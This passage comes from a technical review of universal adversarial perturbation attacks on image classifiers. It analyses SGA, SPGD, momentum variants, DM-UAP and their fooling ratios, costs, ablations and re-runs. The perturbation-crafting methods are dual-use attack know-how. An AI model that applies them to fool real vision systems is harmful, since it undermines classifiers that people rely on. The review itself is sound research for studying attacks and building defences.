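Signs therefore still cancel along the trial path, but they affect the final perturbation only by determining where the algorithm measures its gradients. Successive outer steps can also cancel, though each uses many more gradients than an ordinary sign step on a small batch.

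### What it costs

For VGG16, Liu and colleagues use small batches of 10 and set $M$ so that the algorithm visits each image four times on average. Each large batch of 250 images therefore takes $4 \times 250/10 = 100$ inner steps. The 10,000 training images make 40 large batches, so 20 passes take 800 outer steps and 80,000 inner steps, or 800,000 image gradients at 10 per inner step. SPGD also takes 800 steps but computes only 200,000 image gradients.

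The settings differ between surrogates:

| Surrogate | Small batch | Average visits per image | Inner steps per outer step | Image gradients in 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 2 | 500 | 400,000 |
| GoogLeNet | 2 | 2 | 250 | 400,000 |
| VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 800,000 |
| SPGD, any surrogate | – | 1 | – | 200,000 |

SGA thus keeps as many steps as SPGD but computes two to four times as many gradients. Its inner steps must also run one after another, because each gradient depends on the previous step, whereas SPGD can process its 250 images in parallel. On VGG16, Liu and colleagues found that SGA took about three times as much computing time as SPGD. They consider this acceptable because an attacker computes a universal perturbation only once.

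The visit counts are averages because the algorithm draws its small batches at random. If the draws are independent, about 1.7% of the images in a large batch are never drawn on VGG16, or roughly four of the 250. On AlexNet, with 500 draws of a single image, about 13% are never drawn. Those images can still contribute in later passes.

### What the sum measures

Liu and colleagues describe the total as a low-variance gradient estimate for a single step. This would be accurate if all the gradients were computed at the starting point $\delta$. But with four visits per image, the total would then contain almost no information beyond SPGD's average over the same 250 images. Apart from the randomness in which images SGA draws, any gain over SPGD must therefore come from the trial path.

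The inner steps can move the perturbation far from $\delta$. With $\alpha = 1/255$ and a budget of 10/255, a pixel can cross the whole allowed range, from −10/255 to +10/255, in 20 inner steps, and SGA takes 100 on VGG16 and 500 on AlexNet. Even if a pixel's gradient sign were as random as a coin toss, without the limit the pixel would typically end up about ten steps from its starting point after 100 steps. Most of the gradients in the total can therefore come from perturbations very different from $\delta$, and the total doesn't estimate the gradient at $\delta$.

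The summed gradient is closer to an average of the gradients along a short attack's path. Suppose a pixel's gradient is positive at $\delta$ but turns negative for most of the path as other pixels change. SPGD would raise that pixel, whereas SGA would lower it. Although SGA uses gradients from the whole path, its outer step moves the pixel by only 1/255, and the next trial path starts from there.

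Even without the signs, the projection would make the summed gradients differ from the distance travelled. Once a pixel reaches its limit on the trial path, further gradients in the same direction can't move it, but they still count towards the sum.

This suggests one way SGA might favour broad peaks. Averaging slopes over many nearby points is similar to climbing a blurred version of the loss surface, where narrow peaks are lower and broad ones keep most of their height. The analogy is loose because the trial points drift uphill and don't surround $\delta$ evenly.

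### The resemblance to Reptile

Reptile, an algorithm from meta-learning, has nearly the same structure. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced it to find starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps. Reptile picks a task, trains on it for $k$ steps, moves the starting weights part of the way towards the trained ones, and repeats this with another task. With plain gradient steps, the direction from the starting weights to the trained ones is the negative of the sum of the gradients along the path, because training lowers the loss.

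Liu and colleagues don't cite Reptile, so the connection is an inference from the two update rules. It is useful because Nichol and colleagues worked out what such a sum contains. Take two batches, and let $\bar g_1$ and $\bar g_2$ be their gradients at the starting point. For an attacker, who climbs, the second gradient comes from a point that the first step has already shifted by $\alpha\bar g_1$. To first order in $\alpha$, the sum is

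$$g_1+g_2 \approx \bar g_1+\bar g_2+\alpha H_2\,\bar g_1,$$

where $H_2$ contains the second derivatives of the second batch's loss. Averaged over the two possible orders of the batches, the extra term is

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\nabla\big(\bar g_1\cdot\bar g_2\big).$$

The dot product $\bar g_1\cdot\bar g_2$ is positive when a step that raises the loss on one batch also raises it on the other. The ordinary gradients lead towards a higher loss, and the extra term favours regions where the batches' gradients agree. With $k$ steps there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of batches, so the extra term matters more as $k$ grows.

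This preference seems right for a universal perturbation, because a direction that works for one batch and also helps with the next is more likely to work on new images. However, applying the result to SGA raises several problems.

Nichol and colleagues state that the expansion holds only when the step size times the number of steps is small. In SGA on VGG16, that product is 100/255, or ten times the budget. The formula may still indicate a tendency, but it can't give the size of the effect.

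Reptile trains on one task at a time, so the extra term favours agreement between gradients from the same task, even when different tasks conflict. A universal attack has only one task, and all its batches come from the same pool of images. If the attacker draws two batches independently, the average of $\bar g_1\cdot\bar g_2$ is the squared length of the pool's average gradient. Plain gradient steps on the full pool would produce the same extra term, so the formula gives no reason to prefer small batches. The term also favours steep places, from which the loss can rise quickly, which is different from favouring a flat peak.

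The sign steps change this. SGA moves its trial perturbation by $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, so the extra term for two batches becomes

$$\alpha H_2\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar g_1)=\nabla\big(\alpha\,\bar g_2\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\bar g_1)\big),$$

provided that no entry of $\bar g_1$ is exactly zero. The expression in brackets on the right is the amount by which a sign step on the first batch raises the loss on the second. In the four-pixel example it is −0.69α. The extra term now favours places where sign steps carry over from one batch to another, which is still a kind of agreement.

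Small batches make a difference here because the average of many signs isn't the sign of the average. If 60% of the small batches give a pixel a positive gradient, its trial value rises by an average of 0.2 steps per inner step, enough to cross the whole range in 100 inner steps. At 51%, it rises by an average of only two steps over the same period, and random variation hides the rise. A full-batch sign step would move the 60% and 51% pixels by the same amount. With small batches, the trial value moves steadily on pixels where most batches give the same sign and fluctuates randomly on the others. The disadvantage is that tiny gradients count as much as large ones.

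The outer step then keeps only the sign of each pixel's total, so the path matters only for pixels where it changes that sign. For example, a correction that makes a clearly positive total larger or slightly smaller has no effect.

Nichol and colleagues also observed that ordinary small-batch training sums gradients along a path, and suggested that it may favour agreement between batches automatically. If so, SPGD should benefit as well. The comparison with Reptile may explain why looking ahead helps, but it doesn't by itself explain why SGA would do better than SPGD with small batches. The cancellation argument explains that more directly.

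Chen and colleagues cite Nichol and colleagues and deliberately apply the algorithm to adversarial perturbations. They take a step on each of several models in turn, whereas SGA uses batches of images. Their trial steps use plain gradients. Because gradient sizes varied too much between models, they also developed a version that divides each gradient by its length, and they prove that it favours gradients that point in similar directions, whatever their size. Neither version takes signs along the trial path, so the original argument fits their method much better than it fits SGA.

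They also tested a universal pattern, but it was a visible patch rather than a faint perturbation. They computed it on two object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and measured average precision on new images, where lower precision means a stronger attack. Attacking the average loss of the two detectors left precisions of 8.1 and 19.2, while their full method left 2.3 and 2.1. The full method also includes the step towards flat regions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of summing along a path.

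### Momentum and Nesterov steps

Momentum is an older way to combine gradients before taking a sign. The algorithm keeps a running total $m$, reduces it at each step by a factor $\mu$, and adds the new gradient after dividing it by the sum of its absolute entries:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m+\frac{g}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big).$$

In the four-pixel example with $\mu=0.9$, the first step is the same as before, but all four entries of $m$ are positive at the second, so the two steps add up to (0, 2, 2, 2)α. Momentum keeps pixel 4 moving the right way because its large gradient came first. Pixel 1 ends up at 0 because it moved the wrong way before its large gradient arrived, although later steps would probably correct this.

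At $\mu=0.9$, the weights of all past gradients add up to 10, so momentum pools roughly the last ten batches. With batches of 250, SPGD therefore draws on about 2,500 images per step without computing any additional gradients. This makes SPGD with momentum an important baseline for SGA, since it addresses the same cancellation with much less computation. The attacks that use Adam already had part of this benefit, because Adam also averages past gradients. But Karimireddy and colleagues note that their counterexamples extend to sign steps with momentum, so momentum doesn't fully solve the problem.

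The Nesterov variant adds a one-step lookahead. It first moves the perturbation to where the momentum would carry it, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update $m$. SGA looks ahead similarly, but over a hundred steps or more.

Liu and colleagues add both variants to SGA's inner loop, with $\mu=0.9$, and call the results M-SGA and N-SGA. The corresponding versions of SPGD are M-SPGD and N-SPGD. The paper gives no formula for the combination, so it isn't clear whether the outer total sums the raw gradients or the successive values of $m$. The choice probably matters little on VGG16, because summing the values of $m$ gives nearly the same weight to most of the 100 gradients and less weight only to the last few.

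The momentum results also weakly test the Reptile explanation. Nichol and colleagues found that momentum in the inner loop consistently made their method worse. They suggest this is because the method depends on successive steps coming from different batches, and momentum lets each batch influence several steps. If SGA worked for the same reason, momentum should weaken it too. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, M-SGA had a higher average fooling ratio than plain SGA for all five surrogates. This result fits the cancellation argument better than the Reptile one, although momentum may have helped by steadying the trial path, which could hide some loss of agreement between batches.

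## How much gradient aggregation gained in tests

Liu and colleagues tested SGA with the standard protocol and used SPGD as their main baseline. SPGD's white-box fooling ratio averaged 92.76% over the five networks, and plain SGA's averaged 95.29%. The 95.93% they report for SGA in their headline comparison with older methods is the result for M-SGA, the version with momentum, although the table labels it only "Ours".

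Momentum is a defensible choice for that comparison because AT-UAP, the strongest of the older methods, uses Adam, which also averages past gradients. But momentum accounts for more than half of the lead. M-SGA beats AT-UAP's published average of 94.88% by about one point, while plain SGA beats it by 0.4 points and is slightly behind on GoogLeNet and VGG19. The AT-UAP figures come from its own paper, so leads this small are weak evidence that SGA is the stronger attack.

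### SGA against SPGD

The comparison with SPGD is more reliable because one group ran both attacks on the same networks with the same loss. The means in the last two columns exclude the surrogate.

| Surrogate | SPGD, white-box | SGA, white-box | SPGD, other four networks | SGA, other four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.0% | 97.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.7% | 90.6% | 63.0% | 69.3% |
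| VGG16 | 93.5% | 98.0% | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| VGG19 | 92.9% | 97.4% | 54.3% | 59.2% |
| ResNet152 | 90.8% | 93.2% | 62.4% | 67.8% |
| Mean | 92.8% | 95.3% | 56.1% | 62.0% |

The average gain was 2.5 points, which is substantial given how little room SPGD left for improvement. On VGG16, about 1,000 of the 50,000 validation images kept their label, down from about 3,300 with SPGD.

GoogLeNet is the exception, as SGA did not outperform SPGD in any of four white-box comparisons on it. The two attacks were level in the first. With a loss based on raw class scores instead of probabilities, SGA did worse, at 86.54% against 88.88%. It was also slightly behind when both attacks used momentum and when both used Nesterov steps.

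Transfer improved more. The transfer averages that Liu and colleagues report rise by about 5 to 6 points, depending on the surrogate, but they include the surrogate itself, where there was less to gain. Without the surrogate, the mean gain is 5.9 points. SGA leads in all 20 pairings of two different networks, by 3.4 to 11.2 points, with the largest gain from GoogLeNet to AlexNet. With the other loss, it also leads in all 20, by a mean of 4.2 points.

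Dropping the two pairings between the nearly identical VGG16 and VGG19 only reduces the mean gain from 5.9 to 5.6 points.

The transfer figures make the GoogLeNet result with raw scores look less odd. SGA lost 2.3 points on GoogLeNet itself but gained 5.4 on the other four networks. A perturbation that depends less on the peculiarities of its surrogate would behave like this, and that is roughly what Liu and colleagues hoped to get by looking for flatter optima. But this is one case, and fooling rates are still low for the harder pairs of networks. A perturbation computed on AlexNet fooled ResNet152 on 35.3% of images with SGA and 30.5% with SPGD.

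### How much of this momentum can do

Liu and colleagues also ran SPGD with momentum and reported the results network by network. These are the averages:

| Attack | White-box | Other four networks | Image gradients on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 92.8% | 56.1% | 200,000 |
| SPGD with momentum | 95.2% | 58.6% | 200,000 |
| SGA | 95.3% | 62.0% | 800,000 |
| SGA with momentum | 95.9% | 63.9% | 800,000 |

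On the surrogate, adding momentum to SPGD brings it almost level with plain SGA, with a quarter as many gradients. When both attacks use momentum, SGA's white-box lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.8. With Nesterov steps, the lead is 0.6 points. An attacker who has the target's weights and plenty of images can therefore get nearly all of SGA's benefit by adding momentum to SPGD, which is a one-line change.

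In transfer to the other four networks, however, SGA's lead falls only from 5.9 to 5.4 points when both attacks use momentum. Nesterov steps give nearly the same result.

Momentum reduces the cancellation of signs between batches and closes most of the white-box gap, so cancellation probably explains most of SGA's white-box lead. Momentum closes little of the transfer gap, however. Some cancellation will remain because momentum pools only about ten batches, but the size of SGA's remaining lead suggests that the trial path contributes something else. A preference for broad peaks would be consistent with this, although none of these results measures how broad the peaks are.

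### Five hundred training images

SGA gained the most with 500 training images, half the number of classes. The average white-box fooling ratio rose from 62.98% with SPGD to 78.60% with SGA. The table also includes GAP, the generator method from 2017.

| Attack | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet152 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 86.9% | 57.1% | 70.4% | 65.9% | 47.6% | 65.6% |
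| SPGD | 92.4% | 41.7% | 81.7% | 75.7% | 23.4% | 63.0% |
| SGA | 94.0% | 68.3% | 89.8% | 88.7% | 52.1% | 78.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from GoogLeNet and ResNet152, where SPGD did badly. Liu and colleagues describe SGA's results on AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19 as close to those with 10,000 images. That is generous for the two VGG networks, where the share of images that resist the perturbation rises from 2 or 3% to 10 or 11%.

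A simpler reason why SPGD might fail here is that it takes too few steps. With 500 images in batches of 250, each pass has two batches, so 20 passes give 40 sign steps, compared with 800 in the main test. If Liu and colleagues kept the number of passes fixed, as their settings imply, they reduced the number of updates along with the data. SGA also takes only 40 outer steps, but each follows a hundred or more inner steps, so the reduction would affect it less.

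The test is then still a fair comparison of the two attacks after equal numbers of passes, but it isn't good evidence of how well either generalises from few images, because both may have needed more steps. Making 400 passes over the 500 images would restore the 800 steps, and would take no longer than the main test because the dataset is smaller. The same doubt applies to the VGG16 test with varying numbers of training images, because more images also meant more steps. In that test, SGA stayed ahead of SPGD, and both stopped improving beyond a certain number of images.

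### What the ablations isolate

To test whether SGA does better only because it computes more gradients, Liu and colleagues ran a version that takes the same inner steps, and so computes exactly as many gradients, but keeps the end point of the trial path as the new perturbation. Its average fooling ratio across all five networks was clearly lower than SGA's when the surrogate was VGG16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet or ResNet152.

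So extra gradients don't help if the attacker takes the sign of each one and keeps every step. But that version is the same as SPGD with batches of 10 and the full step size of 1/255. No one would choose those settings for SPGD, because the attack then takes 80,000 noisy steps, each of which moves a pixel by a tenth of its budget.

A small calculation shows how much the step size could matter. Suppose a pixel's gradient is positive in 51% of small batches and always has the same size. The pixel can change by −10 to 10, in units of 1/255. The best change is 10, since the average gradient is positive.

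- If every small batch moves the pixel by one unit, it wanders over the whole range. Its average position in the long run is only about 1.4.
- If the attack sums 100 gradients before each one-unit step, the average position is about 7.6.
- If every small batch moves the pixel by a tenth of a unit, with no summing at all, the average position is again about 7.6.

Smaller steps help because a pixel then needs many more steps in the wrong direction to drift far from its limit. The calculation shows that the ablation can't separate the benefit of summing gradients from the harm of taking large, noisy steps. It doesn't show that small steps would match SGA on a real network, because it ignores how gradients change along the path.

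The missing comparisons are easier to see side by side. These are the costs on VGG16:

| Attack | Batch size | Steps kept | Image gradients | In the paper's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD, 20 passes | 250 | 800 | 200,000 | Yes |
| SGA | 10 inside 250 | 800 | 800,000 | Yes |
| Inner end point kept | 10 | 80,000 | 800,000 | Yes |
| SPGD, 80 passes | 250 | 3,200 | 800,000 | No |
| SPGD, small batches and small steps | 10 | 80,000 | 800,000 | No |

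Either of the last two runs would be a stronger baseline for SGA with the same compute. Running SPGD for 80 passes may improve it little if 800 steps are already enough for it to converge, but only a test could show this.

The other two ablations vary SGA's own settings. On VGG16, Liu and colleagues compared inner batches of 2, 5, 10 and 20 images with plain SPGD, and 10 worked best. They also varied how often the attack visits each image. Performance peaked at four visits and fell with more, plausibly because a longer trial path collects more of its gradients far from the perturbation that the outer step will change.

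Liu and colleagues used the same SPGD settings for every surrogate but varied SGA's. They don't mention a separate set of images for choosing SGA's settings, and in their ablations they score each choice by its average fooling ratio on five networks also used in the main tests.

Luck with the test images can't have raised the results much, since there are 50,000 images and few settings to choose from. The choice of networks is a bigger concern. A transfer test simulates an attacker who has no access to the target and so couldn't measure which inner batch size works best on it. The published transfer figures may therefore be slightly higher than such an attacker could expect. It would also have been fairer to tune SPGD's batch size and step size for each surrogate, or to use one setting of SGA throughout.

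The tables also don't show how much results vary between runs. They give one number for each combination, with no standard deviation, whereas AT-UAP's white-box figures are averages over five runs. The variation may not be negligible. For four of the five surrogates, SPGD with momentum and SPGD with Nesterov steps have five-network averages within 1.6 points of each other. With VGG19 as the surrogate, the averages differ by 2.8 points, and the results against GoogLeNet differ by 6.9. Nesterov steps might suit VGG19 particularly well, but chance is as good an explanation. Chance can't explain why SGA beat SPGD in every transfer pairing, though it could easily account for a point or two in any one of them.

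### The 2025 re-runs

In 2025 another group re-ran these attacks as baselines for its own method, DM-UAP, which also varies the model during the attack. The group's baseline results agree with some of the original results and contradict others.

| Test | Original result | 2025 re-run |
|---|---|---|
| SGA, white-box average | 95.29% (95.93% with momentum) | 94.98% |
| SPGD from AlexNet, average over networks | 56.38% | 61.50% |
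| SGA from AlexNet, average over networks | 61.71% | 60.66% |
| SGA on ResNet152, 500 images | 52.12% | 43.01% |
| AT-UAP on ResNet152, 500 images | – | 80.49% |
| Computing time, SPGD | 25 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Computing time, SGA | 73 minutes | 89 minutes |

The white-box result held up well, with a re-run average only 0.3 points below the original figure for plain SGA. But that average is just 0.1 points above AT-UAP's published 94.88%, so SGA's lead over the closest older method has nearly disappeared. Neither group's figures are enough to rank the two methods on this test.

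The AlexNet result is more surprising because SGA's transfer average was slightly below SPGD's. SGA reproduced well, averaging 60.66% compared with the original 61.71%, but the SPGD baseline scored 5.1 points higher than in the original test, which eliminated SGA's gain. The re-run average presumably includes AlexNet itself, since 60.66% is far above SGA's original average of 52.8% on the other four networks.

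Several explanations are possible, and some fit better than others:

- A different set of AlexNet weights would probably have helped or hurt both attacks, yet SPGD improved a lot and SGA got slightly worse.
- More passes for SPGD would have made it slower relative to SGA. The ratio of SGA's computing time to SPGD's was 2.9 in the original test and 3.2 in the re-run. If the timings used the same settings as the transfer tests, SPGD had no extra computation.
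- Momentum isn't enough on its own, as it brought SPGD only to 58.20% in the original tests.
- A different batch size or step size would cost almost nothing in time, and Liu and colleagues had themselves found that SPGD's performance depends on its batch size. This seems the likeliest cause, although it remains a guess.

The reversal is under one point and could be noise. The rise in SPGD's score is harder to explain as noise, and it suggests that the original gain from AlexNet depended on a weak baseline. AlexNet is the oldest of the five networks, and the same may not be true of the other four.

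The gap with 500 images is too large for noise to explain. AT-UAP fooled ResNet152 on nearly twice as many images as SGA. SGA scored nine points lower than in the original test, which would have put it below the 47.6% that Liu and colleagues measured for GAP. The random choice of 500 images may account for some of the drop, because at least half the classes have no image.

AT-UAP's advantage may come partly from its harder training images. It may also come from running longer, if the re-run kept both methods' default settings. AT-UAP's published setting is 1,000 batches regardless of the size of the training set, while SGA's 20 passes over 500 images give only 40 outer steps. Including the steps that modify the images, AT-UAP would compute about 350,000 image gradients and SGA 40,000.

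Cos-UAP's results on ResNet50 with only 64 augmented photographs also suggest that SGA performed well below what is possible. The explanation is still unknown, but the re-run contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that SGA "can fully exploit the potential of limited samples".

The timings agree better. In the supplement to their paper, Liu and colleagues measured 25 minutes 22 seconds for SPGD and 73 minutes 4 seconds for SGA on VGG16. They reply that the attacker needs to run the computation only once, which is a good reply because an extra 48 minutes is not much. But it doesn't settle whether SGA is the best use of that time, which could also go to a longer run of SPGD, a search for better settings, or computing several perturbations and keeping the best.

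### Other comparisons since 2023

Few other groups have tested SGA on the standard protocol. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) uses the same five networks and 10,000 training images, but lists DF-UAP, Cos-UAP, TRM-UAP and AT-UAP as the state of the art and omits SGA. The results for its own method, TSC-UAP, use the value of its main setting that gave the best fooling ratio on each network, so SGA is not the only method whose settings were chosen this way.

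*Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) had already pointed out that researchers tested their loss functions inside different training procedures, so nobody had compared the losses under the same conditions. The same problem affects any attempt to rank SGA against methods that changed the loss.

A later comparison by another group suggests that averaging gradients can do better than SPGD did in the SGA tests, though it doesn't include SGA. *Boosting Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested Shafahi and colleagues' attack, on which SPGD is based, alongside DF-UAP and Cos-UAP. With a budget of 10, Shafahi and colleagues' attack averaged 94.7% on four convolutional networks, against 94.2% for DF-UAP and 93.6% for Cos-UAP. On VGG16 it reached 95.3%, nearly two points more than SPGD had in the SGA tests.

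According to the paper's description of its white-box tests, the attacked networks were trained on the same 10,000 images as the perturbations, which could make them easier or harder to fool than the standard ones. Still, when a single group ran all three attacks, the simplest was at least as good as two later ones. The same experiment shows that the usual budget leaves little room for improvement. With a budget of 2, the simple attack fooled those four networks on only 19.0 to 36.2% of images, so a stronger method would have had much more room to improve on it.

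*Enhancing Generalization of Invisible Facial Privacy Cloak via Gradient Accumulation* (2024) applies SGA's two-level scheme to another task, computing a single mask that a person can add to all their photographs to prevent face recognition. The inner steps take one photograph at a time, and the outer step uses the accumulated gradients. This replaces the average over all the photographs used in an earlier method, OPOM. Zhong and Deng, who co-wrote the SGA paper, also created OPOM, so the 2024 paper is better read as a continuation of the same research than as an independent test.

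*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests SGA as a baseline for its own method, on models that match photographs with captions. The perturbations come from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. All the attacks, including SGA, lost much of their effect on unseen models and datasets, but the new method transferred better than SGA. The new method corrects each gradient with past gradients and estimates of future ones. N-SGA is similar, with both momentum and a lookahead, so it would be a more demanding baseline than plain SGA.

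Research on per-input attacks has had similar trouble with baselines. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) is a large benchmark of attacks designed for transfer. Among the gradient methods, plain repeated sign steps transferred worst. VMI-FGSM, which steadies its updates with gradients from nearby points, did much better. Several later methods, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, did not beat it, which the paper attributes to unfair comparisons in their original evaluations. The best result came from MEF, which samples gradients around the current image to find a flat optimum. These results give some indirect support to SGA's use of gradients from places other than the current perturbation, and to its gains in transfer, but they come from attacks that only have to work on one image.

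## 2023 to 2026: optimising against many models

Nearly all the attacks so far take their gradients from a single network, and they are at their weakest on other networks. An attacker who has several networks can use gradients from all of them. The simplest way is to average the loss over $K$ surrogates as well as over the images:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_k(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

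A pattern that raises the loss of several networks at once has less room to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

### Two surrogates

Liu and colleagues tried this with AlexNet and VGG16 as surrogates and ResNet50 as an additional target. The average fooling ratio over the six networks was 74.10% with SPGD and 76.31% with SGA. Zhang, Xu and colleagues repeated the test in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) and got 67.31% with SPGD, 74.18% with SGA and 76.88% with their own method, DM-UAP. Those averages include the two surrogates, so the table also gives the mean over the four networks the attacker did not use.

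| Attack | All six, original | Four unseen, original | All six, re-run | Four unseen, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 74.1% | 64.2% | 67.3% | 59.1% |
| SPGD with momentum | 74.4% | 64.3% | 69.1% | 61.0% |
| AT-UAP | – | – | 72.2% | 63.4% |
| SGA | 76.3% | 67.0% | 74.2% | 66.4% |
| SGA with momentum | 77.1% | 68.0% | 73.9% | 66.3% |
| DM-UAP | – | – | 76.9% | 68.3% |

SGA's lead over SPGD on the unseen networks is 2.8 points in the original test and 7.3 in the re-run. The lead grew mostly because SPGD scored much lower in the re-run, particularly on AlexNet. In the original test, every attack fooled AlexNet on at least 93.8% of images. In the re-run, SPGD fooled it on 71.0%, and only DM-UAP exceeded 83%. But all four attacks common to both tests scored higher on VGG16 in the re-run.

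The re-run perturbations therefore favoured VGG16 over AlexNet. SPGD fooled the re-run's AlexNet on 96.3% of images when it was the only surrogate, so that network wasn't unusually hard to fool. Averaging over networks allows this imbalance, just as averaging over images lets one image with a large gradient dominate. The two groups may have capped or scaled the losses differently, but that is a guess.

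The imbalance also inflates DM-UAP's 2.7-point lead over SGA. More than half of that lead comes from AlexNet, one of DM-UAP's own surrogates, and on the unseen networks the lead is 1.9 points. SGA with momentum, as Liu and colleagues originally measured it, has a slightly higher six-network average than DM-UAP.

### DM-UAP: moving the weights and the images

Few attackers have a large collection of suitable networks. DM-UAP makes variants of a single network by moving its weights a little during the attack. It also moves the training images to make them harder to fool, as AT-UAP does. The full objective is

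$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(f_{\theta_i^*}(x_i^*+\delta),\,y_i\big),\qquad (\theta_i^*,x_i^*)=\arg\min_{\substack{\|\theta'-\theta\|_2\le\rho\\ \|x'-x_i\|_2\le r}} L\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's original weights, $\rho$ limits how far the weights may move and $r$ limits how far each image may move. The inner minimisation looks for nearby weights and a nearby image that together make the network as sure as possible of its original answer. The outer maximisation looks for a perturbation that overturns the answer anyway.

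AT-UAP moves the images, so the perturbation has to cross the decision boundary with some margin. Moving the weights shifts the boundary, which also requires extra margin. This margin should help on another network, where the boundary is in a different place.

Finding separate weights for every image would take far too much memory. The algorithm therefore shares one set of moved weights across a batch and discards it afterwards:

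```
δ ← random values within the budget
for pass t = 1 to 20:
    ρ_t ← ρ · t/20
    r_t ← r · t/20
    for each batch of 125 images:
        w ← the original weights
        take 10 steps on w, each of length ρ_t/10,
            to lower the average loss on the unchanged images
        take 10 steps on each image, within distance r_t,
            to lower its loss under the weights w
        take one Adam step on δ,
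            to raise the loss on the moved images plus δ, under w
        δ ← Π(δ)
return δ
```

Ten steps of length $\rho_t/10$ can't move the weights more than $\rho_t$ from their starting point, so the steps need no projection. The default limits are $\rho=1$ and $r=32$. VGG16 has about 138 million weights, so a movement of length 1, spread evenly across them, changes each by less than 0.0001.

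The inner steps leave out $\delta$, as in AT-UAP, so the updated weights and images are not necessarily the ones that best resist the current perturbation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method with 500 training images. Letting the limits grow from pass to pass worked much better than using the full limits from the start. Moving the weights before the images always worked better than moving neither. Moving the images first was sometimes worse than moving neither, and alternating single steps between the two was always worse. Their explanation is that weights should adapt only to real photographs, because fitting them to altered images makes the network worse at the real ones.

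They also tried a range of values for each limit, and moving both weights and images beat moving either alone at every value. This is the best evidence that moving the weights helps, because the comparison with moving only the images changes nothing else in the method.

### What DM-UAP gained

The next table averages the same group's results over the five standard surrogates. "Other four" is the mean on the networks the attacker did not use.

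| Attack | White-box, 10,000 images | Other four, 10,000 images | White-box, 500 images | Other four, 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 91.7% | 56.1% | 60.4% | 32.2% |
| AT-UAP | 94.7% | 57.7% | 86.6% | 48.7% |
| SGA | 94.5% | 61.2% | 77.9% | 47.8% |
| DM-UAP | 95.9% | 64.3% | 92.3% | 59.4% |

With 500 images, DM-UAP's white-box average is close to the average SPGD reached with 10,000 in the original SGA tests. DM-UAP updates the perturbation only 80 times, in 20 passes over the 500 images with four batches per pass.

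The paper's headline figure is DM-UAP's 12.1-point average gain over SGA with 500 images, measured across all five targets, including the surrogate. The result with ResNet152 as the surrogate raises this average considerably, since DM-UAP leads by 26.4 points there and by an average of 8.5 with the other four surrogates. SGA is also a weak baseline with so few images. AT-UAP averages slightly higher than SGA, and DM-UAP's lead over it is 9.7 points, which is still large. With 10,000 images, DM-UAP leads SGA by 2.8 points.

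In white-box tests with 10,000 images, DM-UAP averages 95.92%, almost the same as the 95.93% that Liu and colleagues had already reported for SGA with momentum. DM-UAP does better on GoogLeNet and worse on ResNet152. Zhang and colleagues ran SGA with momentum with two surrogates, but their white-box table lists only plain SGA, at 94.98%. That average is slightly generous to SGA because it includes 90.64% on GoogLeNet, the same value as in the SGA paper, whereas their own transfer table has 88.46%.

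The two methods are almost as close on transfer. SGA with momentum averaged 63.9% on the other four networks in the original tests, and DM-UAP averaged 64.3%. These figures come from different groups, so they don't show which method is better. There is no good evidence that DM-UAP beats the best version of SGA when training images are plentiful.

#### Transformer surrogates

Zhang and colleagues also computed perturbations on four image transformers and tested them on the five convolutional networks. These are the average fooling ratios:

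| Surrogate | SPGD | SGA | AT-UAP | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 40.5% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 54.6% |
| ViT-L | 30.1% | 39.2% | 45.1% | 50.0% |
| DeiT-S | 30.9% | 42.9% | 49.1% | 53.1% |
| DeiT-B | 32.8% | 35.9% | 36.6% | 39.5% |

The attacks rank in the same order on every surrogate. AT-UAP beats SGA here, although SGA transferred better between convolutional networks when both had 10,000 images. Harder training images seem to help more than summed gradients when the target has a very different design. Moving the weights adds another 2.9 to 6.0 points.

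The choice of surrogate matters as much as the choice of attack. With DM-UAP, switching from DeiT-B to DeiT-S, a smaller version of the same network, raises the average by 13.6 points, about as much as switching from SPGD to DM-UAP does on ViT-B. The group did not test transfer in the opposite direction, from convolutional networks to transformers.

#### Cost, and what survives cleaning

On VGG16, DM-UAP took 2 hours 21 minutes, about 1.6 times as long as SGA, twice as long as AT-UAP and five times as long as SPGD. It makes 21 backward passes for every batch: ten for the weights, ten for the images and one for the perturbation. Over 20 epochs of 10,000 images, it computes 4.2 million image gradients, compared with 800,000 for SGA. The difference in running time is smaller, probably because SGA's inner batches of ten use the GPU inefficiently.

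Many defences clean an image before it reaches the network, which can remove the differences between attacks. After JPEG compression, the average fooling ratio was 67.7% for SPGD, 78.6% for SGA and 80.1% for DM-UAP. After DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with an image generator, it was 37.8%, 37.8% and 39.7%. Cleaning may itself change some labels, so even these ratios may overstate the effect of the perturbations.

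### X-Transfer: a pool of CLIP encoders

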